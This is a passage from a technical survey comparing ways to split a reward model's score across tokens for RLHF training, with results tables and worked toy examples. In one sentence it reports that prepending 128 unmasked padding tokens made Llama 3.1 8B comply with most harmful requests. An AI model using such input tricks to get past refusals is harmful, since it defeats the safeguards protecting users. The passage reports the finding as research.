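*Sequential Integrated Gradients* (Enguehard, 2023) repeats the comparison with the mask token instead of padding as the reference. The straight line then beat Sanyal and Ren's paths on the same log-probability measure in all nine combinations, which suggests that the paths' earlier advantage came partly from a poor reference input. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (Sinha Roy and Kundu, 2024) also uses paths near real words but chooses the points differently. It reports better results than existing methods on almost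 all its measures for sentiment classification and question answering.

Enguehard's own proposal is to move one word at a time. Each word travels from the mask token to its real embedding while all the others keep their real values, so most of the sentence is always intact. This method beat ordinary integrated gradients on the log-probability measure in eight of nine combinations. However, as Enguehard shows, a word's attributions, summed over its coordinates, equal

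F(x) − F(x with that word masked)

which is the definition of occlusion. The only further step is to rescale all the attributions in a sentence by a common factor. For token rewards, the method is therefore an expensive way to compute occlusion: a response of N tokens needs N separate paths, each with its own gradients, where occlusion needs N + 1 forward passes. It also loses completeness over the whole response.

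Enguehard's results are therefore evidence that occlusion finds influential words better than integrated gradients does, at least when the test is to mask words, which is close to what occlusion does. The same experiments show that a more accurate integral adds little. For BERT, going from 50 to 250 steps reduced the error in the total from 0.304 to 0.055, but the change in log-probability went only from −0.981 to −0.999.

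### The start of the path

If the null vector is zero, the path has a further problem that comes from normalisation. Llama and many other recent models rescale each hidden state before a layer uses it, with an operation called RMSNorm:

RMSNorm(h) = h / √(mean(h²) + ε)

followed by learned weights. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Take an embedding e whose root-mean-square size is 0.02, with ε = 0.000001. At point α on the path the first normalisation receives αe, and its output is e multiplied by

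c(α) = α / √(0.0004·α² + 0.000001)

After 5% of the path, c(0.05) = 35.4, which is 71% of the final value, c(1) = 49.9. The rest of the path hardly changes the first layer's input, because normalisation cancels changes in length once ε is negligible. The slope of c falls from 1,000 at the start of the path to 0.12 at the end.

A coarse sum can miss much of this early change. With 20 steps at k/m, the first point is at α = 0.05, after most of the change has happened, and the sum recovers only 51% of the normalised output. With 50 steps it recovers 80%, and it takes about 200 to reach 95%. Sampling the middle of each interval instead recovers 99% with 20 steps, more than the original rule recovers with 200. These percentages don't carry over directly to the error in a full network's score, because some of the signal bypasses the normalisation through residual connections and later layers normalise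 again.

Several papers derive parts of this behaviour. *Spike No More* (2023) and *Observable Propagation* (2023) show that the gradient through a normalisation layer is inversely proportional to the size of its input. *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (2026) describes how the layer becomes linear, with a slope of about 1/√ε, for inputs well below the scale of √ε. In the example, √ε is 0.001, which the embedding reaches 5% of the way along the path. *LibraGrad* (2024), a paper on vision transformers, proves the extreme case for LayerNorm, a similar operation that also subtracts the mean. With a zero reference and a fixed number of steps, the layer's sum tends to zero as ε shrinks, although the exact integral is still complete.

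The one-pass estimate, gradient × embedding, does worse here. With a zero null vector, it uses only the slope at the end of the path, which is 0.12, whereas the average slope over the path is 49.9, so it captures about 0.25% of what reaches the first layer through the normalisation. Grad2Reward uses this formula, so if its judge normalises embeddings of this size in the same way, its attributions must come almost entirely from the residual connections and the later layers. Using a padding token with an ordinary non-zero embedding as the null vector avoids most of the problem, because a mix of two unrelated embeddings of equal size never shrinks below about 70% of that size.

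*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) measured gradients along such a path to attribute Llama 3.2's prediction of the word "liberal", for which the clue in the text was "Columbia". A single gradient at the real input picked out "Columbia", but integrated gradients with 20 points attributed most of the influence to the earliest tokens. Gradients at points on the path close to zero were large, fell on the first few positions, and dominated the sum. At intermediate points, the highest values often went to function words such as "and".

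They blame the attention sink, language models' tendency to attend heavily to the first tokens, whatever they are. Normalisation should also produce large gradients near zero, and the measurements don't separate the two causes. Their path also shrinks the entire input, whereas a reward model's prompt would stay intact and occupy the early positions, so the distortion may well be milder there, but this would have to be measured. They score each token by the length of its attribution vector instead of the sum of its coordinates, so their scores have no sign and don't add up to the output.

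### Results on larger models

Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues also compared the methods on six language models. In one test, a model predicted the last word of a passage. They removed the 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens that a method ranked highest and averaged the change in the log-probability of the correct word, so a more negative number means a better ranking. They ran the test once with zero vectors in place of the removed tokens and once with padding tokens.

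| Model | Integrated gradients, zero vectors | Gradient × embedding, zero vectors | Integrated gradients, padding | Gradient × embedding, padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −1.19 | −1.28 | −1.36 | −1.61 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.69 | −1.12 | −0.77 | −1.32 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −1.71 | −1.72 | −2.06 | −2.06 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | −1.39 | −1.39 | −1.80 | −1.81 |
| Gemma 3 1B | −0.69 | −1.56 | −0.81 | −0.80 |
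| Gemma 3 4B | −1.50 | −1.70 | −0.51 | −0.51 |

The path integral is worse on the Llama models and makes no difference on the Qwen models. On Gemma, the result depends on what replaces the removed tokens. Integrated gradients was clearly better in one comparison, translation with Gemma 3 4B (−1.34 against −1.17), but that gap also disappeared when padding replaced the removed tokens.

Older models gave the opposite result. In Enguehard's sentiment classification experiments with BERT and related models, integrated gradients beat gradient × embedding in all nine combinations, often by a wide margin (−1.96 against −0.41 for one classifier). *GrAInS* (2025), which uses attributions to steer language and vision-language models while they run, also found integrated gradients the most reliable option. But it compared them only with the plain gradient and the gradient averaged over noisy inputs,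 so it did not test the method that reward attribution mostly uses.

A reward model resembles both groups. The two that Hu and colleagues train with are built on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, which are closer to the models in the table, but they produce one overall assessment of a text, as a sentiment classifier does. The results on Llama and Qwen seem the better guide because the trouble near zero comes from the architecture, but a direct comparison on a reward model would be better evidence than either set of results.

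### Cost

Each step requires a forward and a backward pass through the reward model. Under the assumptions of the previous section, with responses of 500 tokens, integrated gradients takes about 24 minutes of GPU time per update with 20 steps and one hour with 50. The one-pass estimate takes just over a minute, and occlusion takes five hours. Over a run of 1,000 updates, integrated gradients takes 400 to 1,000 GPU-hours.

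Integrated gradients saves more compute relative to occlusion as responses get longer, because the number of steps doesn't depend on the number of tokens. For responses of 5,000 tokens, integrated gradients with 20 to 50 steps takes 4 to 10 GPU-hours per update, while occlusion takes about 500. As with occlusion, the prompt's stored keys and values can be reused at every step. However, if the path needs 200 steps, responses of 500 tokens take four GPU-hours per update, which eliminates most of the saving over occlusion.

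Singh and colleagues found that their continuation-based reward outperformed plain GRPO at equal numbers of updates but finished 7.8 percentage points behind it at equal training time. Integrated gradients has much less overhead than that reward, but it would still have to improve on the one-pass estimate by enough to justify 20 to 50 times the attribution computation.

### Integrated gradients as a training reward

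A brief literature search found no experiment that trains a policy on full integrated gradients of a reward model's score, though a longer search might find one. The closest methods, from Wu and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Hu and colleagues, compute gradients only once, at the real response. *From Outcome to Representation* (2026) combines a path integral with outcome rewards such as correctness, but it integrates over a model's hidden states and uses the result to find the internal components behind the model's reasoning, not to reward tokens.

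Before reward models were used for chatbots, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) considered integrated gradients in *RUDDER* for tasks such as Atari games, where a reward can arrive long after the action that earned it. They trained a network to predict the total return from a complete sequence of states and actions, then divided the prediction among the steps. A reward model could serve as that network without further training.

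Arjona-Medina and colleagues list three ways to divide the prediction: differences between consecutive predictions, integrated gradients, and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network by fixed rules. They reject the plain gradient because it measures only the effect of a slight change to an action and can miss what the action contributed. This supports integrated gradients over the one-pass estimate. But they prefer differences of predictions because the other two methods use information from later in the sequence to reward an earlier step, which is likely to make the rewards noisy.

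*RUDDER* also proves that the optimal policies stay the same if the redistributed rewards in every sequence add up to the original return. Because of completeness, integrated gradients meets this condition once the trainer adds R(E′) to the rewards. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find an optimal policy, though, and the usual updates may not find one when an early token's reward depends on later tokens.

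Suppose that, in the toy scorer, the policy has written the good point at position 1 and position 3 is empty. If position 2 is filler, integrated gradients gives token 1 a credit of 1. If position 2 repeats the point, each of the two tokens gets 0.5. The response scores 1 in both cases, so the repetition adds nothing to the score. But PPO with token rewards evaluates the choice at position 2 using only the rewards from that position onward. These include the 0.5 that the repetition earns but not the 0.5 that token 1 loses, so the policy learns to repeat itself, even though the attributions sum exactly to the score. Rewarding each token by the change in the reward model's predicted score would give the repetition zero, provided the model can score an unfinished response.

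## Attention, Shapley values and prefix differences as other ways to split the score

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, pay each token the change in the score when the policy adds it to the response:

c_t = R(x, y_1 … y_t) − R(x, y_1 … y_{t−1})

Here R(x, y_1 … y_t) is the reward model's score for the prompt x followed by the first t tokens. On the toy scorer, the running score goes from 0 to 1 with the first token, stays at 1 with the second, and falls to 0.5 with the third. The prefix differences are 1, 0 and −0.5, so the first token to make the good point gets all the credit for it, and the flaw gets its full penalty.

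### Prefix differences

When the credits are added up, every prefix score except the first and last cancels, so the total is R(x, y) − R(x), where R(x) is the score of the prompt with no response. R(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, so subtracting it doesn't change which response has the highest total.

RED also adds very little computation. A reward model already computes a hidden state at every position when it scores a response, and RED applies the final linear layer to all of them. It needs no backward pass or altered inputs.

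Prefix differences have another advantage that occlusion, integrated gradients and Shapley values lack. Without discounting, the rewards from token t onward add up to

R(x, y) − R(x, y_1 … y_{t−1})

The second term depends only on the text before token t, so it is the same whichever token the policy picks there. It therefore acts as a policy-gradient baseline, which can change how noisy the updates are but not their average direction. This holds only approximately in PPO, because the usual advantage estimator relies partly on the value network's predictions, which are poor early in training.

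This helps because the prefix scores may be unreliable. Nikulkov found that most standard reward models perform close to chance on half-finished responses. Li and colleagues use such models without retraining, arguing that the final layer already gives a cumulative evaluation at each token, but Nikulkov's results make that hard to accept as a general claim.

To test how much accuracy matters, Li and colleagues added random noise to every token's reward except the last and subtracted the total from the last one. Even with noise as large as the spread of the rewards themselves, training beat PPO with the sparse reward. They take this as evidence that an imperfect split can still work. But in the sum of rewards from token t onward, this noise cancels except for the part from earlier tokens, which the choice at t can't affect. The test therefore doesn't cover systematic errors in a method that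 can't cancel them, such as always giving too much reward to the last word of a sentence.

The reported gains are large in some cases. On Nectar, a question-answering dataset, PPO raised the average test reward of LLaMA-7B from −1.845 to 1.455, and RED raised it to 3.475. The RED policy's answers won 59.5% of GPT-4-judged comparisons with the starting model's answers, while plain PPO's won 33.5%. With Qwen2.5-7B, the reward rose only from 4.155 to 4.504, and the GPT-4 win rate from 28.5% to 33.5%.

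In one experiment on safety data, RED raised the helpfulness score from 1.326 to 2.270 but lowered the share of safe responses from 44.2% to 37.0%. The experiment used separate models for helpfulness and harm, and REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, an optimiser without a value network.

### Shapley values

Prefix differences depend on the order of the text. Swapping tokens 1 and 2 of the toy scorer would change which one gets credit for the good point. Shapley values remove this dependence. The tokens are revealed one at a time, starting from a blank response, and token i's Shapley value is the change in score when it is revealed, averaged over all possible orders. Each token keeps its place in the text regardless of when it is revealed.

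Token 1 comes before token 2 in three of the six possible orders. It adds 1 to the score in those three and 0 in the others, so its Shapley value is 0.5. Token 2 gets the same, and token 3 gets −0.5 because it lowers the score by that amount in every order. The general formula is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where N is the number of tokens, S runs over all sets of tokens that exclude i, and v(S) is the score when only the tokens in S are present. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the tokens in S come before i.

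Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) favour Shapley values in *SCAR* because no other rule that uses only the scores v(S) satisfies the completeness, dummy and linearity axioms and gives equal credit to tokens with the same effect.

When two tokens make the same point, occlusion measures each token's effect only with the other present, while Shapley values also include its effect with the other absent. Shapley values split the credit equally between the two tokens, which seems a fair description of a finished text. As a reward for writing the second token, they have the same fault as integrated gradients, because the repetition still receives 0.5.

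### Why integrated gradients agrees on the toy scorer

Suppose each token arrives at a random time between 0 and 1, so the tokens arrive in a random order. When token i arrives at time t, each other token has already arrived with probability t, independently of the rest. The average change in the score at that moment is the average score with token i minus the average score without it.

The toy scorer is multilinear, meaning that it is linear in each variable when the others are fixed. The average change therefore equals the slope for token i at the point where every variable is t, which is the slope that integrated gradients uses at that point of its path. Averaging over t gives both the Shapley value and the integrated gradients attribution, so the two are equal for this scorer.

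Real networks are not multilinear between the null token's embedding and the real one's, so integrated gradients can differ from Shapley values. Take two scorers with two tokens, x1·x2 and x1²·x2. They agree whenever each variable is 0 or 1, so they give the same score to any actual text, and both have Shapley values of 0.5 and 0.5. Integrated gradients gives 0.5 and 0.5 for the first scorer but 2/3 and 1/3 for the second, only because the two score mixed embeddings differently.

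### Shapley values as token rewards

Calculating exact Shapley values requires scoring every subset of the tokens, which takes 2^N evaluations for N tokens, or about nine quadrillion for 53 tokens. Cao and colleagues' method, SCAR, reduces this number by treating larger units as the players in longer responses. Each unit is a token in very short responses, a phrase found by a grammatical parser in medium ones, and a sentence in long ones. SCAR replaces missing units with empty spaces. It gives each unit's reward at the unit's last token, so all tokens in a phrase share the credit that comes at its end.

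They then replace Shapley values with Owen values, which put the units into groups and consider only orders that keep each group together. This reduces the number of evaluations to roughly N². Owen values can differ from Shapley values, although Koo and colleagues, who also use them, write that the two provably give the same result. Suppose three tokens make the same point, and the response scores 1 if at least one of them is present and 0 otherwise. Each token has a Shapley value of 1/3. If tokens 1 and 2 are grouped as a phrase, half of the remaining orders begin with the phrase and half with token 3, so the Owen values are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2.

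The grouping therefore affects the credit, and a mistake in the formula can also change it. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025), which restates SCAR, gives an equation for Owen values that contains only the group's share, whereas the full definition also divides that share among the group's members. Taken literally, the equation would assign 1/2 to each of the three tokens, for a total of 1.5. SCAR itself calculates Owen values with a standard software package.

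Another difficulty is that Cao and colleagues define the value of the blank response as 0, so that the credits add up to the whole score, but a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. If every actual score rises by 10 while the blank response stays at 0, the first unit in each order gets the extra 10. Each unit comes first equally often, so in a response with 20 units each gains 0.5. Using the reward model's own score for the blank response avoids this, though the credits then add up to the difference between the full response's score and the blank's, as with integrated gradients.

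Shapley values also require the reward model to score very incomplete text. The formula gives equal total weight to every size of S, so about half the weight falls on comparisons in which more than half of the response is missing. The damage Hase and colleagues found in heavily masked inputs is therefore a greater concern for Shapley values than for occlusion.

Cao and colleagues report higher average test rewards than the sparse reward on all three of their tasks, over five training runs each:

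| Task | Policy | Sparse reward | Uniform reward | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | GPT-2 small | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR) | Pythia-1B | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Helpful dialogue | OpenLLaMA-7B | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

The uniform reward spreads the score evenly over the tokens, so it tests the effect of dense rewards without attribution. SCAR clearly beat it. Language-model judges preferred SCAR's output to that of sparse-reward training in 61.2% of comparisons on summaries and 56.3% on dialogue. These gains are respectable but smaller than the rise in summary reward from 1.60 to 4.35 might suggest.

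For summaries of 53 tokens, 1,000 training steps took 48 GPU-hours with single tokens as players and 7 with phrases. The rewards were comparable, though Cao and colleagues ran each version only once. In the same GPU time, the phrase version reached higher rewards than attention credit, while the token version lagged behind.

For a long response of 500 tokens, N² is 250,000 evaluations. With the GPU and reward model assumed earlier for occlusion, token-level Owen values would take about 2,500 GPU-hours per update, roughly 500 times as many as occlusion.

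Later work uses larger units than tokens as the players. *ShapE-GRPO* (2026) divides a reward among several candidate recommendations in one response and argues that they suit the theory better than tokens because their order doesn't affect the reward. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) uses a bargaining rule to divide the reward among sentences, then divides each sentence's share among its tokens. The shares are never negative, so a bad token in a good response is still reinforced.

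### SHAP and LIME

The linear formula that LIME fits to the scores of masked copies of the response is

g(z) = φ_0 + φ_1·z_1 + … + φ_N·z_N

Each z_i is 1 if token i is present and 0 if a mask replaces it, and φ_i is the token's attribution. Koo and colleagues point out that SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, fits the same kind of formula, so the two methods differ mainly in how they weight the masked copies and whether they penalise complicated fits.

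LIME's attributions can change considerably with the weights given to the masked copies. On the toy scorer, weighting all eight copies equally gives 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, the same as the Shapley values. LIME normally gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. If the weights match masks that keep each token with probability 0.9, the fit gives 0.1, 0.1 and −0.5. This is close to occlusion's 0, 0 and −0.5 because the copies with the most weight have few tokens missing. LIME's attributions are not generally guaranteed to add up to the difference in score.

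### Attention weights

Attention weights can split a transformer reward model's score among tokens with little extra computation, because the model already computes them when it scores the response. Chan and colleagues' method, Attention Based Credit (ABC), averages the last layer's attention weights over the heads and rescales them to sum to 1 over the response, which gives each token's fraction of the score. The method needs no masks, null token or gradients.

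In their experiments, ABC learned to write positive film reviews in fewer than half the steps that sparse PPO needed. The table shows their average rewards during training:

| Task | Sparse reward | Uniform reward | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Helpful dialogue | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

A judge also preferred ABC's dialogue responses to those of sparse PPO 69.3% of the time. But the uniform reward, which carries no information about which tokens matter, accounts for 0.66 of ABC's 0.77-point lead in dialogue. The film reviews are better evidence for the attention weights, because most of the benefit on that task disappeared when Chan and colleagues used the policy's attention instead of the reward model's.

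Researchers have long disputed whether attention weights explain a network's output. Cao and colleagues cite a 2019 paper on each side, *Attention is not Explanation* by Jain and Wallace and *Attention is not not Explanation* by Wiegreffe and Pinter. Koo and colleagues side with the first, arguing that the attention on a token may not correlate with the token's effect on the output.

An attention head computes a weighted sum of value vectors, α_1·v_1 + … + α_N·v_N. The effect of position i on the score depends on both the weight α_i and how the vector v_i affects the layers above. ABC uses only α_i, so two tokens that each have a weight of 0.2 get equal rewards even if one's vector raises the score and the other's lowers it.

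Using the last layer causes a separate problem, because each position there already holds information from many earlier tokens. A large weight on a full stop may therefore reflect an assessment of the whole sentence that the network has stored there. In an example from Cao and colleagues, ABC gives substantial credit to the final full stop of a film review and almost none to important earlier words. In the same sentence, SCAR gives 4.0 to "moving" and 2.2 to "powerful", with negative credit within "disturbing to sit through".

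Chan and colleagues acknowledge that ABC can't give opposite signs to tokens in the same response. They note that a mixed response will often score near zero, which limits the error. But that depends on the zero point. If a constant shift raises a mixed response's score from 0 to 10, a flaw that gets 10% of the attention receives a reward of 1 instead of 0.

Later comparisons are less favourable to ABC. Li and colleagues found that it reached lower test rewards than sparse PPO on both Nectar and TL;DR, with both base models they tried:

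| Dataset and base model | Sparse PPO | PPO with ABC | PPO with RED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nectar, LLaMA-7B | 1.455 | −0.428 | 3.475 |
| Nectar, LLaMA3-8B | 3.965 | 2.482 | 5.625 |
| TL;DR, LLaMA-7B | 0.218 | 0.151 | 0.222 |
| TL;DR, LLaMA3-8B | 1.883 | 1.682 | 1.986 |

The result on summaries is weak evidence against ABC. GPT-4 preferred the LLaMA-7B policy trained with ABC to the starting model 60.5% of the time, compared with 56.5% for sparse PPO. But on Nectar, GPT-4's judgments also went against ABC. Cao and colleagues had trouble reproducing the original summarisation results and switched to different code. Attention credit seems to help in some settings and hurt in others, and nobody has a good way to predict which.

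### The methods compared

The table describes each method's attributions before they are converted into token-level rewards. N is the number of tokens in the response. The computation listed excludes the forward pass that scores the response.

| Method | Extra computation | Negative credit | Credits add up to | Credit when two tokens make the same point | Toy scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Almost none | No | The score | Follows the attention weights | Not defined |
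| Prefix differences | Almost none | Yes | Score minus the prompt-only score | All to the earlier token | 1, 0, −0.5 |
| Gradient × embedding | One backward pass | Yes | No fixed total | None to either | 0, 0, −0.5 |
| Occlusion | N forward passes | Yes | No fixed total | None to either | 0, 0, −0.5 |
| Integrated gradients | Often 20 to 200 forward and backward passes | Yes | Score minus the null response's score | Shared, equally if interchangeable | 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 |
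| LIME | One forward pass per masked copy | Yes | No fixed total | Depends on the weights of the copies | 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 with equal weights |
| Shapley values | Up to 2^N forward passes | Yes | Score minus the blank response's score | Equal | 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 |
| Owen values | About N² forward passes | Yes | Score minus the blank response's score | Equal for two tokens, may depend on the grouping for more | 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 |

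Prefix differences look best for training in almost every respect, but they need a reward model that gives meaningful scores to partial responses. The one-pass gradient is attractive mainly because it uses only the final score, which is the one the reward model was trained on, and still takes little compute.

### SHAP, LIME and attention in the same trainer

Koo and colleagues compared SHAP, LIME and attention under PPO, giving the token-level shares of the score a weight of 0.8 and the sparse reward at the final token a weight of 0.2.

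They ran two sets of experiments:

- On the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences between chatbot responses, the policy was an instruction-tuned OpenLLaMA model with 7 billion parameters. The reward model had 3 billion.
- On UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-rated responses to general instructions, the policy was Llama 3.2 Instruct with 3 billion parameters. The reward model was a 1-billion-parameter version that they fine-tuned on the same data.

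They also tuned the weights with Bayesian optimisation, which searches for good settings by fitting a statistical model to the results so far. In each of 25 trials, they trained the policy on 80 samples with one set of weights and measured its average reward on validation prompts. They spread the first five sets of weights over the available range and used the statistical model to choose the other 20. They then used the best weights in a full PPO run.

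The win rates below come from AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo compared each policy's responses with the starting model's, and are corrected for response length. GPT-4 Turbo also graded the answers to MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions.

| Training reward | HH-RLHF test reward | HH-RLHF win rate | UltraFeedback test reward | UltraFeedback win rate | UltraFeedback MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
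| None (starting model) | 5.40 | – | 4.34 | – | 7.2 |
| Sparse | 5.94 | 48.7% | 4.35 | 57.64% | 7.17 |
| Attention | 6.24 | 51.40% | 4.42 | 61.40% | 7.28 |
| SHAP | 5.91 | 53.95% | 4.46 | 53.81% | 7.81 |
| LIME | 5.86 | 54.36% | 4.46 | 59.20% | 7.28 |
| SHAP, tuned | 5.99 | 55.75% | 4.37 | 60.82% | 7.37 |
| LIME, tuned | 6.26 | 57.62% | 4.37 | 56.73% | 7.59 |
| SHAP and attention, tuned | 6.47 | 56.90% | 4.48 | 51.08% | 7.71 |
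| LIME and attention, tuned | 6.30 | 54.09% | 4.45 | 55.03% | 7.03 |
| SHAP and LIME, tuned | 6.58 | 56.28% | 4.51 | 64.82% | 7.61 |
| All three, tuned | 5.74 | 51.00% | 4.44 | 59.64% | 7.38 |

With fixed weights, SHAP and LIME had higher win rates than attention on HH-RLHF, although attention had the highest test reward. Koo and colleagues suggest that SHAP and LIME overfit the reward model less. On UltraFeedback, attention had the highest win rate and SHAP the lowest, below the sparse reward. But the same SHAP policy had the highest MT-Bench grade in the table.

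Tuning raised SHAP's win rate on both datasets, by 1.8 and 7.0 points. It raised LIME's win rate by 3.3 points on HH-RLHF but lowered it by 2.5 points on UltraFeedback. The combination of SHAP and LIME had the highest test reward on both datasets, but this may be partly due to luck, since it was one of several combinations tested.

Combining all three methods did worse on every measure than combining SHAP and LIME alone, even though the search could have matched any pair by setting the third weight to zero. Koo and colleagues conclude that their search did not explore enough, which is plausible with 25 trials of 80 samples. They also started each trial from the best policy so far instead of from scratch, so a later trial could score well because it inherited a better policy, regardless of its weights.

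In the example Koo and colleagues examined, almost all the token-level methods gave considerable credit to the final token, which also keeps the sparse reward. They suspect this is because training uses the reward model's output at that token. The rewards used in training may therefore have been more similar across methods than the methods' names suggest.

The softmax makes this more likely. A score of 6 over 150 tokens averages 0.04 per token, and if two attributions differ by 0.1, the softmax gives the larger one a share only 11% bigger. Unless a few tokens dominate, SHAP and LIME would give nearly uniform rewards. The comparison doesn't include a uniform reward, so it can't show how much of any gain came from the attributions. The softmax also removes the attributions' signs. On the toy scorer, it would turn the flaw's Shapley value of −0.5 into a positive share of 16%.

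The results table gives one number for each method, with no range across training runs. Chan and colleagues report an uncertainty of 1.6 points for a single AlpacaEval 2 win rate, and that excludes variation between runs. Cao and colleagues trained OpenLLaMA-7B on the same dataset and with the same 3-billion-parameter reward model as Koo and colleagues, but Cao's sparse baseline scored 6.93 and Koo's scored 5.94. That gap of 0.99 is wider than the 0.84 between the best and worst trained policies in the HH-RLHF column above, so implementation details may matter as much as the choice between SHAP, LIME and attention.

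## What a token is compared with

Occlusion, gradient × embedding, integrated gradients and Shapley values all compare a token with something that could replace it. Researchers disagree about what that should be. Wu and colleagues use the padding token. Zhang and colleagues use the zero vector, which they chose for simplicity while noting that other choices are possible.

Choosing a reference is difficult because most networks have no input that means "nothing here". *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives the example of a medical model that takes a patient's blood sugar as an input. Zero is not a neutral reference for this model, because a blood sugar of zero would be fatal. If a patient had that reading, integrated gradients with a zero reference would give it no credit for the model's prediction of danger, because the formula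 multiplies by the difference between the input and the reference. For the same reason, a black reference image gives no credit to black pixels, even when they make up the object in the photograph.

In text, any token identical to the null token gets zero credit. If the null token is the end-of-sequence token, the last token of every complete response therefore gets zero credit. Using padding as the null token has little effect of this kind, because padding almost never occurs inside a response.

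### The same response with two null tokens

Suppose a reward model adds up a value for each token, and a response has three tokens with values 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2. If the null token has a value of 0, those values are also the attributions. If the null token has a value of 0.2, every attribution falls by 0.2. The table also shows each token's share of the credit under two rules, a softmax and shares by absolute value.

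| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Null token worth 0** | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Softmax share | 41% | 34% | 25% |
| Share by absolute value | 50% | 17% | 33% |
| **Null token worth 0.2** | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| Softmax share | 41% | 34% | 25% |
| Share by absolute value | 17% | 17% | 67% |

Token 2 raises the score in the first comparison and lowers it in the second. Both results are correct, since a token worth 0.1 is better than one worth 0 and worse than one worth 0.2. Switching attribution methods wouldn't change either result, because occlusion, the one-pass gradient, integrated gradients and Shapley values all give the same numbers on a linear scorer.

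The softmax shares stay the same because a softmax depends only on the differences between attributions. The shares by absolute value change a lot, and the harmful token gets two thirds of the credit. If these tokens made up a reasoning step with a positive score, Wu and colleagues' rule would give the largest reward to the worst token.

A constant shift per token also makes the total depend on length. Suppose two responses both score 5, but one has 10 tokens and the other has 20. With a null token worth 0.2, their attributions add up to 3 and 1. With a null token worth −0.2, they add up to 7 and 9. Using the raw attributions as rewards would push the policy towards short answers in the first case and long ones in the second, although the two responses have the same score. Subtracting the same constant once from every response would be harmless because it would act as a policy-gradient baseline,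 but subtracting it once per token is different because the policy controls how many tokens it writes. Methods that divide a fixed total among the tokens avoid this problem.

Real reward models are not linear, so the shift varies from token to token. The softmax shares therefore change too, though the part of the shift common to all tokens still does not affect them.

The score of an all-null response can also vary with length in less regular ways. Sinha Roy and Kundu measured a language model's output on inputs that contained only mask tokens or only padding:

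| Input | 1 token | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All mask tokens | 1.36 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| All padding tokens | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.12 |

They prefer the mask token because it gives an output closer to zero. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* uses the same criterion to choose between zero, mask, padding and mean vectors. A reward model's zero point is arbitrary, so a better reason to prefer the mask token here is that the output it gives hardly changes beyond 25 tokens. The total credit would therefore depend less on the length of the response.

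### The candidates

Each reference makes a different comparison, and a reward model's training covers some of them better than others.

| Reference | What the attribution measures | Whether training includes such inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Zero vector | The effect of having no embedding at this position | No |
| Padding token | The effect of having a filler token here | Depends on the model, since many mask padding |
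| End-of-sequence token | The effect of an ending in the middle of the response | Only at the end of a turn or text |
| Vocabulary mean | Roughly, the effect of having a random token here | No, as a vector |
| Mask token | The effect of hiding the word | Only if the underlying model trained with masks |
| Sampled replacement words | The effect of choosing this word over plausible alternatives | Mostly |
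| Average over many references | The effect relative to a typical input | Yes for real texts, no for mixtures of them |

The **zero vector** is easy to use but can make gradients unstable. *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025) describes training autoregressive language models with some input tokens hidden. Gradients often became infinite when zero vectors replaced the hidden tokens, and using the average embedding of the vocabulary instead solved the problem. This is consistent with the steep slope of normalisation layers near zero. The instability is mainly a concern for integrated gradients, which takes gradients close to the reference.

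**Padding** normally makes the texts in a batch the same length, and an attention mask hides it from the other positions. A network may therefore never have been trained on padding it can attend to. Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, put up to 128 unmasked padding tokens in front of prompts to ten chat models. Llama 2 7B responded to "Are you a human?" with an empty answer at 8 padding tokens and gibberish at 16. Answer quality fell sharply from four tokens onward in both Llama 2 models and in Qwen 1.8B, while the Gemma models held up well. Llama 3.1 8B mostly refused harmful requests with fewer than 32 padding tokens, but complied with 77.5% of them at 128.

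Those tests looked at generated text, not reward scores. Occlusion also inserts only one padding token at a time, which should do much less damage than inserting 128. The results are therefore more worrying for integrated gradients and Shapley values, which also use inputs with most or all of the response missing.

In Qwen models, the padding token also marks boundaries between documents during pre-training, so the models have at least seen it. But it may not be neutral, because the text after a document boundary is usually unrelated to the text before it. Putting a boundary in the middle of a solution might lower the score by weakening the connection to earlier steps, an effect that has little to do with the missing word.

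The reward model has also seen the **end-of-sequence token** in training, but only at the end of a response. Replacing a word with it makes the response appear to end and then continue, which the model is likely to penalise whatever the original word was.

The **vocabulary mean** is an artificial vector, but under the one-pass estimate it has a simple interpretation. The estimate is linear in the null vector, so averaging over replacements by every token v in a vocabulary of V tokens gives

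(1/V) Σ_v g_i · (e_i − e_v) = g_i · (e_i − ē)

where ē is the mean embedding. Using the mean once is therefore the same as averaging the estimates for every possible replacement. Most of those replacements would be nonsense in any given sentence, since the vocabulary includes fragments of code and words from many languages. Exact occlusion doesn't have this shortcut, because the score at the average embedding can differ from the average of the scores.

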